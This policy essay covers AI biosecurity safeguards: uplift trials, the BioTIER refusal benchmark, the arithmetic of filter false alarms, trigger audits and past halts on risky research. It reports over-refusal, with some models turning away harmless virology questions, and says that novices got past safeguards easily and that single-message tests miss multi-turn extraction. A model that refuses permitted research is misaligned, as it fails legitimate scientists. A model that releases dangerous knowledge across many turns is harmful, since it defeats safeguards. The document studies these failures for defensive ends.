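METR would like trials about every six months to check whether the benchmarks are still reliable. Between trials, developers would release models on benchmark evidence and tighten the safeguards if a trial showed that the benchmarks had understated the risk. METR acknowledges that this works only for releases that developers can reverse. Before publishing open weights, a developer would need the laboratory evidence or a good reason to believe that the model adds nothing to those already public.

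It helps to set the trigger before seeing the results. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) did this in a study for Amazon, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. They asked 527 non-experts to write plans for attacks with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear materials, and experts graded the plans without knowing which participants had used AI. The team would count an uplift as material only if it was statistically significant, was at least a tenth of the grading scale, and appeared both when people used the model from the start and when they used it to revise an earlier plan.

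By that standard, the model gave no material uplift in biology. Yet the experts rated 19% of its biological assistance as equal to instruction from an expert, above the study's 10% threshold for that measure. A trigger based on expert-level instruction would have fired for all four kinds of weapon, while one based on material uplift fired only for radiological weapons. Amazon then added safeguards against radiological misuse and retested the model, which no longer crossed the threshold. Nobody carried out the plans, so the grades are expert opinions about what would have worked.

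Even a good measurement of uplift has to be translated into risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a hypothetical repeat of the laboratory trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. In the earlier $100 billion example, doubling the probability of harm raises the share that safeguards must prevent from 90% to 95%. A developer can work out this kind of consequence before the trial and write it into the trigger.

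### Caught misuse and blocked research

Once a developer has decided which requests are dangerous, the model's safeguards have to recognise them. This is a weakness in practice, since 89.6% of the novices who used AI in Zhang and colleagues' study gave no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards.

Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, measure how well models refuse the right requests. Fifteen experts wrote 542 prompts in three grades:

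| Grade | Prompts | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Topics that could contribute to catastrophe | 249 | Nobody among ordinary users |
| Dual-use biomedical research | 149 | Verified researchers |
| Ordinary biology, including harmless questions close to the line | 144 | Everyone |

The team gave each of 52 models every prompt ten times, assuming that the user was an ordinary member of the public. Models should therefore have refused the first two grades of prompt and answered the third. The share of dangerous prompts they refused ranged from 5.6% to 96.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest score but answered only 76.3% of the harmless prompts, while most models answered more than 98% of them. The Claude models' mistaken refusals were concentrated in topics close to dangerous ones, so a student asking about plant cells would seldom be refused, but a virologist might be refused every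 day.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar compromise in an open-weight model. Across all kinds of harm, Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and answers 81.5% of harmless ones.

Better detection can let a model refuse more dangerous prompts without refusing many more harmless ones. When Marshall and colleagues retested Gemini 3.1 Pro in July 2026, a few weeks after the first test, it refused 73.5% of the dangerous prompts, up from 45.5%, and still answered nearly all the harmless ones. Over the same weeks, the refusal rate for dangerous prompts fell from 67.2% to 52.3% for GPT-5.5 and from 80.2% to 68.0% for Grok 4.20. A laboratory that relied in July on a May test of any of these models would have substantially misjudged how often the model refused dangerous prompts.

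The benchmark counts an answer as a failure whether or not it is accurate enough to help anyone. Some prompts hide a request inside a research scenario, but each prompt is a single message, so a model that does well may still give the answer to someone who works towards it over a long conversation. More than 40% of the dangerous prompts that the four strongest models answered were on a single topic, which Marshall and colleagues keep secret for safety.

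*Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (Mahato, 2026) records four actions a system can take: allowing an answer, adding a warning, removing part of the answer, and refusing. A mistaken warning does almost no harm to an honest user, who would lose the whole answer to a mistaken refusal. But a warning also leaves a dangerous user with all the information. The paper's main results group warnings, removals and refusals together as "interventions", so they cannot show which of the three offers the best compromise.

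They do show which part of a system deserves the credit. If P is 1 when the model's provider refuses a request and 0 otherwise, and D does the same for a filter added later, the system intervenes when

P + (1 − P)D = 1

The later filter only handles what the provider lets through, so it can't undo the provider's false alarms. Mahato tested this arrangement on 104 pairs of prompts, each with one harmless version and one that a model should refuse.

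| System | Harmful prompts stopped | Harmless prompts stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's refusals alone | 92 of 104 | 31 of 104 |
| With an AI moderator added | 92 of 104 | 42 of 104 |
| With a rule-based filter added | 95 of 104 | 31 of 104 |

The AI moderator added 11 false alarms and caught nothing new, although some or all of those alarms may have been garbled replies that the study's rules counted as false alarms. The rule-based filter looks better, but in earlier tests many of its decisions depended on whether an answer contained numbered steps, so it partly detects the layout of instructions, whatever they are for. Neither combination met the study's requirement to intervene on fewer than 20% of harmless prompts.

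Mahato also tried using AI judges to check whether an edited answer still contained the worrying information. In the main test, they recognised the direction of a change in 36% to 59% of cases, below the required 90%. A developer who plans to remove the dangerous part of an answer and deliver the rest should therefore have experts read many of the results.

### False alarms when danger is rare

Nearly three quarters of BioTIER's prompts are dangerous, but hardly any requests in ordinary use are, so a detector's alarms are much more likely to be false in ordinary use than on BioTIER. If a system received one million requests, ten of them dangerous, a detector that caught 95% of the dangerous requests and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the others would raise about 5,000 false alarms and nine or ten correct ones.

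- Of the ten dangerous requests, it flags nine or ten (9.5 on average).
- Of the 999,990 harmless requests, it flags about 5,000.

A hard stop on every flag would halt more than 500 harmless requests for each dangerous one. In general, if π is the share of requests that are dangerous, s the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of harmless requests that it flags, the chance that a flagged request is dangerous is

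sπ / (sπ + f(1 − π))

Here this is about 0.2%, even though most people would call the detector very accurate. Raising s from 95% to 100% would barely change it, but halving f would nearly double it.

Some users will get far more false alarms than others. Suppose 10,000 of the million requests come from people who study pathogens, and these requests account for 4,000 of the 5,000 false alarms. The system would then wrongly flag 40% of their requests and about 0.1% of everyone else's. A system with an average false alarm rate of 0.5% can therefore be almost useless to the scientists who develop vaccines.

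A second check can remove most of the false alarms. In the table, an independent reviewer confirms 90% of the dangerous requests that reach them and wrongly confirms 2% of the harmless ones. A reviewer misled by the same features as the detector clears only half of the harmless requests. The last row combines a more sensitive detector with a better reviewer. The detector catches 99% of dangerous requests but flags 2% of harmless ones, and the reviewer confirms 95% of the dangerous requests that reach them and wrongly confirms 1% of the harmless ones.

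| Arrangement | Dangerous requests stopped | Harmless requests stopped | Harmless per dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop on every flag | 9.5 | 5,000 | 526 |
| Independent second check | 8.6 | 100 | 12 |
| Second check misled by the same features | 8.6 | 2,500 | 292 |
| More sensitive detector, better second check | 9.4 | 200 | 21 |

The last arrangement catches almost as many dangerous requests as stopping every flagged request would, and it halts only 200 harmless ones. However, somebody has to review about 20,000 flags, which takes nearly 1,700 hours at five minutes each, compared with about 420 hours for the original detector's 5,000 flags. Developers can reduce this work by using another AI system for the second check, but that system should rely on different information, such as the user's declared project, rather than just rereading the same text.

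Some developers soften the response to a flagged request instead. Anthropic deliberately made the first biology filters on Claude Fable 5 cautious, and when they flag a request, an older, less capable model answers it. According to IntuitionLabs, an update in August 2026 cut switches to the older model by about 85%. Fewer switches help researchers, but the update is an improvement only if the filters still catch as much misuse as before.

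### When to stop on every flag

In the table, the independent second check lets through about one more dangerous request, on average, than stopping on every flag, but it blocks 4,900 fewer harmless ones. Stopping on every flag therefore blocks about 5,200 more harmless requests for each additional dangerous request it catches. If a blocked answer costs an honest user $20 in lost time, catching that additional request costs about $100,000. For a possible loss of $100 billion, this is worth paying if a dangerous request that gets through has more than a one in a million chance of leading to the loss.

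In an automated laboratory, halting a harmless run might cost $2,000 in materials and time. By the same calculation, a halt is then justified only if the chance of harm is at least about one in 10,000. If the risk per request were similar, it could make sense to refuse every flagged question in a chat window but send flagged experiments to a reviewer. Experiments usually carry more risk, though, because a person who is ready to run one is closer to causing harm than a person asking a question. The calculation also assumes that blocked users give up, but some would probably turn to another model, since the most permissive one in BioTIER answered 95% of the dangerous prompts.

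Stopping on every flag is much easier to justify when a larger share of requests is dangerous. If the same detector screens 1,000 requests that involve a listed pathogen, and ten of them are dangerous, it catches 9.5 on average and raises only about five false alarms. This is a good reason to narrow the set of requests by some other fact, such as an unverified customer or a listed organism, before applying a detector.

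A stop is also right when the step can't be undone and the second check would come too late. The laboratory can halt the step until the reviewer decides whether to release it. For a shipment of DNA, that review is worth a day's delay. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for security alarms gives the reviewer less time, but it also pauses the work if the reviewer can't rule out a real breach.

### Auditing a trigger

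The people who run a detector see its alarms but not its misses, so they have to look for the misses. One way is to insert seeded cases, test requests that should set off the trigger. Somebody outside the team should write them, and the reviewers should not know which requests are tests. A seeded DNA order needs a reliable block later in the process so that nobody makes the DNA if the screening fails. If the detector caught 59 varied cases in a row, the team could be fairly confident that it catches more than 95% of similar cases.

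Seeded cases also help reviewers stay alert. In the example, a reviewer would normally see about one dangerous request in every 527 flags. If auditors add 50 seeded cases that the detector flags, about one flag in 85 should lead to a stop.

The audit should record which component caught each case. Otherwise a laboratory may credit its own filter for refusals that came from the model's provider, and notice the mistake only when the provider changes its policy. Three of the four models in BioTIER's repeat test changed substantially within weeks, so the team should rerun the cases after every update and at least monthly. When testing a model's abilities, the testers also need to bring out its best performance. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes how its testers took OpenAI's suggestions for doing this while keeping control of their methods.

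Seeded cases only cover dangers that somebody has thought of, so auditors should also read a sample of the requests that the detector let through. The US policy's audits of scientists who say the rules do not apply to them are one such check. But a purely random sample will probably miss rare dangers, as it would with routine laboratory requests. If auditors read 3,000 cleared requests and find nothing wrong, up to about one in 1,000 of the rest could still be dangerous. In a system with a million requests, that could mean almost 1,000 misses. To show that there were fewer than ten, auditors would have to read about 300,000 and find nothing wrong.

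Most of the sample should come from places where misses are likely, such as requests that scored just below the detector's threshold, accounts with earlier alarms, and projects that recently gained a new tool. A small part should still be random, because auditors can be wrong about where to look. They should also read some of the flagged requests to measure how much honest work the trigger blocks and in which fields.

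Incident reports can reveal failures that neither method finds. After an accident, a near miss or a case of misuse, the team should search the logs for the first point at which the trigger could have fired. If it fired and nobody acted, a better detector would not have helped. Users should also have an easy way to report wrongful stops. A lack of reports is weak evidence of safety, since people often do not notice misuse or prefer not to mention their mistakes.

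For the university group with the influenza vaccine, an audit could take one afternoon a month. The biosafety officer submits a few requests that the stop condition forbids, such as one whose form lists a second viral gene. The cloud laboratory agrees to the test beforehand, and a block prevents any real order. The officer checks that the software refuses the requests, that staff cancel the pending runs within an hour, and that the right people are told. The officer also reads about 20 approved requests, mostly from rounds where the agent tried something new. Any request that should have been stopped but wasn't becomes a test case the following month.

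## Lifting a stop, and what earlier halts cost

After a trigger has correctly stopped the work, somebody has to decide when it may resume. Biologists have halted whole lines of research several times, and how well those halts ended depended largely on what people had decided at the start.

### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1976

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it in bacteria. One of them, Paul Berg of Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after colleagues objected. In July 1974, Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and on copying the DNA of animal viruses in bacteria.

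Researchers seem to have complied even though nobody had been hurt and the letter had no legal force, perhaps because the request was narrow and temporary. The halt was to last until scientists had assessed the hazards better or found ways to contain them, and the letter called for an international meeting early the next year.

The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. About 150 participants agreed that most of the work could resume under containment that matched its estimated risk. For the riskier experiments, they wanted researchers to use bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. They kept a few experiments off limits, including copying DNA from the most dangerous pathogens. Graded safeguards, with a hard stop for those few experiments, therefore replaced the moratorium. NIH issued similar rules in June 1976 and relaxed most of them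 over the next several years. Later versions of the rules are still in force, although NIH proposed in August 2026 to replace them.

The moratorium itself delayed some experiments by only about seven months. The rules that followed probably hindered research more. In 1978, a Harvard group that wanted to copy the human insulin gene had to travel to a British military laboratory for strict enough containment, and contamination ruined the experiment. A rival team working with Genentech succeeded first, using synthetic DNA, which the strictest rules did not cover.

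Decades of work have since produced no known epidemic from recombinant DNA, so the original fears look exaggerated. But much of the early evidence for this came from contained experiments after the restart, and a longer moratorium would have delayed it. For example, NIH scientists put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into weakened bacteria under the strictest containment, and found that mice exposed to these bacteria were far less likely to become infected than mice given the virus itself.

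Asilomar is a better model for preventing accidents than for preventing misuse, because the organisers left biological weapons off the agenda.

### The funding pause of 2014 to 2017

After the dispute over the H5N1 papers by Fouchier and Kawaoka, influenza researchers agreed in January 2012 to stop such work for 60 days. The halt lasted a year, according to The Scientist's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*.

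The US government imposed its own halt in October 2014, stopping new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or better at spreading. Two mishaps at government laboratories, one with anthrax and one with bird flu, prompted the halt. According to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*, the pause stopped 21 projects, and 10 of them later received funding through case-by-case exemptions.

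The government could withhold new money at once, but experiments already under way were harder to deal with. Kawaoka told NPR that he would start no new projects and would consult NIH about the current ones (Greenfieldboyce, 2014).

NIH lifted the pause on 19 December 2017, after just over three years. On the same day, the health department published a framework for reviewing research on enhanced pathogens that could cause a pandemic. This framework was a condition for ending the pause, according to BioCentury's *Federal funding ban lifted for pathogen research* (2017). Each remaining project had to pass the new review before it could restart, as CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* reported, and Kawaoka's team planned to propose experiments it could not do during the pause.

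Reviewers had to ask whether the benefits justified the risks, and whether a safer method could answer the same question equally well. Francis Collins, then director of NIH, called the framework "just a way of regularizing the process", since officials had been exempting individual projects throughout the halt. Those exemptions had in effect tested the system that replaced the halt.

Accidents had prompted the pause, but it ended with the adoption of a new way of reviewing proposals, so the condition for restarting did not quite match the reason for stopping. Such a review can reduce the number of dangerous experiments, but it does not make anyone more careful in the lab. Marc Lipsitch made a related point in 2017 when he told reporters that "accident after accident has been the result of human mistakes."

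Critics also say that the pause failed to stop some of the research it should have covered. Britschgi (2025), in *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research*, writes that NIH kept funding gain-of-function work on SARS-like coronaviruses in Wuhan throughout the pause. NIH officials have maintained that this work fell outside the pause's definition. The pause's list of viruses was clear enough, but people could still disagree about which experiments on them counted.

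### The suspensions of 2025

Politics, rather than a particular accident, prompted the executive order of May 2025. It told agencies to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research in countries of concern and to suspend it elsewhere while the White House wrote a new policy. In June, NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) gave grant holders until the end of the month to check their projects and ruled out exceptions for any that met the definition.

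In July, NIH suspended about 40 projects. Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for better treatment of tuberculosis and HIV, counted at least 22 on tuberculosis. NIH had flagged 12 of these under the part of the definition that covers resistance to treatment. The group says most of the studies looked for genes that help the bacterium resist antibiotics or evade the immune system, and some tried to weaken the bacterium. In a letter to the White House, NIH listed another 172 awards for possible suspension. 虎嗅网 reports that NIH has since suspended at least several more projects.

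People inside NIH disagreed about who was supposed to judge the projects. Treatment Action Group cites a Washington Post report that NIH's deputy director, Matthew Memoli, added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies to the list that agency experts had considered safe. OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause* reproduces NIH's reply, which said that the leadership had asked only for projects that could potentially meet the definition, and that staff had "inappropriately made an assessment" and shortened the list.

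Pausing every possible match and sorting them afterwards can be sensible when the danger is urgent, but the sorting has to be quick. At three working days per project, five reviewers could review 40 projects in about five weeks. On 24 November 2026, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a page of policy updates for its researchers, still listed the projects as paused.

Supporters of a strict ban also disliked the list. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, told Britschgi that staff responsible for virology had failed to report dozens of projects on SARS, MERS and bird flu. This is one critic's account, but it fits the list, which included almost no virology. The halt may therefore have stopped a lot of harmless work while missing some of the work that had prompted it.

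Most of these projects have so far lost more than 16 months of research. In a July 2025 letter, ASM and other scientific societies warned that the suspensions were hampering the development of treatments and diagnostic tests. Nobody has published an estimate of how much risk the suspensions removed.

The three halts differ most in how they provided for their own end.

| | 1974 moratorium | 2014 pause | 2025 suspensions |
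|---|---|---|---|
| Clear scope | Yes, two kinds of experiment | Partly: three kinds of virus, but disputes over which experiments counted | No, any infectious agent or toxin and seven broad outcomes |
| Exception route | None | Yes, used for 10 of 21 projects | None |
| Dated review | Yes, a meeting early in 1975 | No fixed end date | A new policy within 120 days, which took more than 14 months |
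| Stated restart condition | Better knowledge of the hazards, or a way to contain them | A new review framework | At first "at least until" a new policy; now agency guidance and a working review system |

NIH has set a clear condition for lifting the suspensions, but only the government can meet it. A tuberculosis researcher with a harmless project can do nothing to speed up the restart. The White House science office must review the July 2026 policy at least every four years, but no deadline applies to reviews of the individual pauses.

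Even if the guidance arrives by mid-January 2027, the first projects may wait longer, because the United States Government gives the review body a target of 90 days per project. A project that NIH suspended in July 2025 might then resume in April 2027, after 21 months.

### What the record can show

A tally of the documented effects of past halts will show mostly drawbacks, because prevented accidents leave no record, while delayed projects leave evidence such as an unpaid grant or a paper published three years late.

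None of the projects halted by the 2014 pause caused a severe outbreak during it, but that is almost no evidence that the pause worked, or that it was unnecessary. The 11 projects without exemptions lost just over three years each, or about 35 project-years in total. Even if each project had a one in 1,000 chance per year of starting a severe outbreak, which would be alarmingly high, there would still have been about a 97% chance of no outbreak if all 11 had gone ahead.

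The value of the pause depends almost entirely on the unknown chance of an outbreak. If a year's delay costs $1 million per project and an outbreak would cost $100 billion, the pause was worthwhile if that chance was above one in 100,000 per project per year. Lipsitch has calculated that the risk of a laboratory infection starting a pandemic is higher than people recognise. Supporters of the research would put it much lower, and three years without an outbreak are consistent with both views.

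Near misses would be more informative because they are more common. If each of the 10 exempted projects had one near miss every five years, there would have been about six in three years. Reviewers could have used reports of them to see which procedures failed and whether the same failures were likely in the projects still on hold. A halt with some exemptions can therefore produce evidence for judging the halt, if somebody collects the reports.

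The record of harm from halts is incomplete too, because it includes scientists who lost grants but not patients who would have received better drugs. Treatment Action Group puts deaths from tuberculosis at 1.3 million a year. Suppose the suspended projects together had a 1% chance of leading to a treatment that prevents a tenth of these deaths. Each year of delay would then result in about 1,300 more deaths on average, and no one could identify the people who died because of it. The 1% and the tenth are invented, but the example shows that missing evidence can hide harm from a halt as well as harm from the research.

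### Too long or too short

Some people expect any temporary halt to become permanent, and past halts partly support that expectation. The influenza researchers' 60-day halt lasted a year. The 2014 pause, which Chemistry World's *NIH resumes funding for research to create more dangerous pathogens* describes as "supposed to be temporary", lasted more than three years. The 2025 suspensions are still in place more than a year after the deadline for the policy that was meant to replace them. Halts probably run long partly because an official who lifts one may get the blame for a later accident, while hardly anyone gets the blame for research that never happened.

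Still, every one of these halts except the latest has ended, though the effect on a single laboratory can be permanent. WUSF's *After NIH grant cuts, breast cancer research at Harvard slowed* (2026) describes a funding freeze unrelated to safety. The government froze Joan Brugge's $7 million cancer grant in April 2025 and restored it in September, but by then her laboratory had lost seven of its 18 employees. The government had also barred her from applying for the next round of grants. A judge lifted that ban, but she had missed the deadline for renewal, so the freeze may end the project even though it lasted only five months.

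The opposite complaint is that officials lift halts before dealing with the danger. In 2017, Lipsitch called the new framework "a small step forward" but thought a proper review should reject experiments of this kind altogether. Ebright objected that the framework did not explicitly require the benefits to exceed the risks. Britschgi reports that the panel created under it reviewed only a handful of experiments and let almost all proceed unchanged.

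The small number of reviews could mean that scientists proposed few dangerous experiments. It could also reflect how funding agencies chose projects for the panel, since they had an interest in avoiding delay. A published framework is therefore not proof that a review system works.

 

Lifting a stop would be safer if the new system first had to handle some real cases, including at least one that it refused or changed.

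Both complaints can be right about the same halt. If it ends on the same date for every project, harmless ones wait too long and dangerous ones may resume too easily. Deciding project by project avoids this, and nearly half the projects got such a decision through the 2014 exemptions.

### Rules for restarting

The person who decides to restart the work should not be someone who gains from it, but the decision does not always have to be made at the highest level. NIH's draft biosafety policy offers a useful model in its rules for lowering the containment of dangerous organisms. According to NIH's comparison of the old and new rules, the agency would approve the first request for organisms in the two highest risk groups. A local biosafety committee could then approve lower containment for organisms that NIH had already cleared for it. Restarts could work the same way, with an outside body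 deciding the first case of each kind and the institution deciding later ones that closely resemble it.

The evidence for lifting a halt should address whatever caused it, and the group should be able to produce that evidence. After an equipment fault, the group should find the fault and show that the repair works. For a suspended tuberculosis project, it might show that its experiments would not create resistance to any drug that doctors rely on. If work is halted until new rules are ready, the people who will apply the rules should try them out before the halt ends. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) describes a workshop where 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers discussed the 2024 US policy. One participant said that people in their position "literally don't know how to apply this". Participants also feared that research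 would move to places with weaker rules, which becomes more likely the longer a halt lasts.

The first step after a halt should be small and easy to reverse. The Asilomar participants relied on weakened bacteria for this purpose. An automated laboratory could begin with harmless material and an operator in the room, and return to unattended runs only after a series of runs without the fault. Twenty-nine such runs in a row would be fairly good evidence that the fault affects fewer than one run in ten. But the trial has to resemble the original work closely enough to reveal the fault, since a robot that dropped sealed tubes after ten hours will probably pass a one-hour test.

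A restart can also leave part of the work off limits. In October 2026, NIH revived a network that studies emerging diseases but barred it from hunting for new viruses in wildlife. Researchers consider the ban at odds with the programme's mission, according to SEJ's *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions* (2026). A narrower restart is worthwhile only if the remaining work can still be useful, so reviewers should ask the scientists whether it can before settling the terms.

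A halt needs a plan for people and materials from the first day. In May 2025, before the suspensions began, NIH asked grant holders to identify "safe actions to halt such research", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). Asking first was right, because a laboratory needs time to decide which cultures to freeze and which to destroy. Stored samples need a named keeper and a regular inventory, or they may be forgotten, as smallpox vials were for decades on the NIH campus.

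A funder can stop an experiment and keep paying the people who run it, who can analyse earlier data, maintain the samples and prepare the evidence for the restart. The funder should also extend grant and renewal deadlines by the length of the halt. This costs money, but it makes the halt easier to reverse, and scientists will be more willing to report a problem if their colleagues won't lose their jobs over it.

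Every halt should have a review date and a rule, set in advance, for what happens if the reviewers miss it. Letting all work resume automatically would be reckless for an extreme-risk pathogen, because the most dangerous project could restart just because the committee was slow. But keeping everything halted gives the committee no reason to hurry. A reasonable compromise is to let low-risk projects resume under their previous safeguards and keep the others halted, while requiring a more senior official to publish the reason for the delay and set a new date. Exemptions should also be public, as far as security allows. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who briefly advised NIH on its new policy, told Britschgi that internal arguments had centred on how much the public would see and whether agencies could bypass the process on national security grounds.

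For the university group with the influenza vaccine, a halt might last only a week. Suppose the software blocks a request that lists a second viral gene, and the biosafety officer finds that a student had copied the form from an older project. The group removes the old form, and the officer and an outside reviewer confirm the correction and test that the software still blocks the same request. During the halt, the samples stay in a freezer under a named person's care, and the student works on the results from earlier rounds. In the first round after the halt, a person approves each request and watches the run. If nothing goes wrong, the group returns to approving whole rounds.
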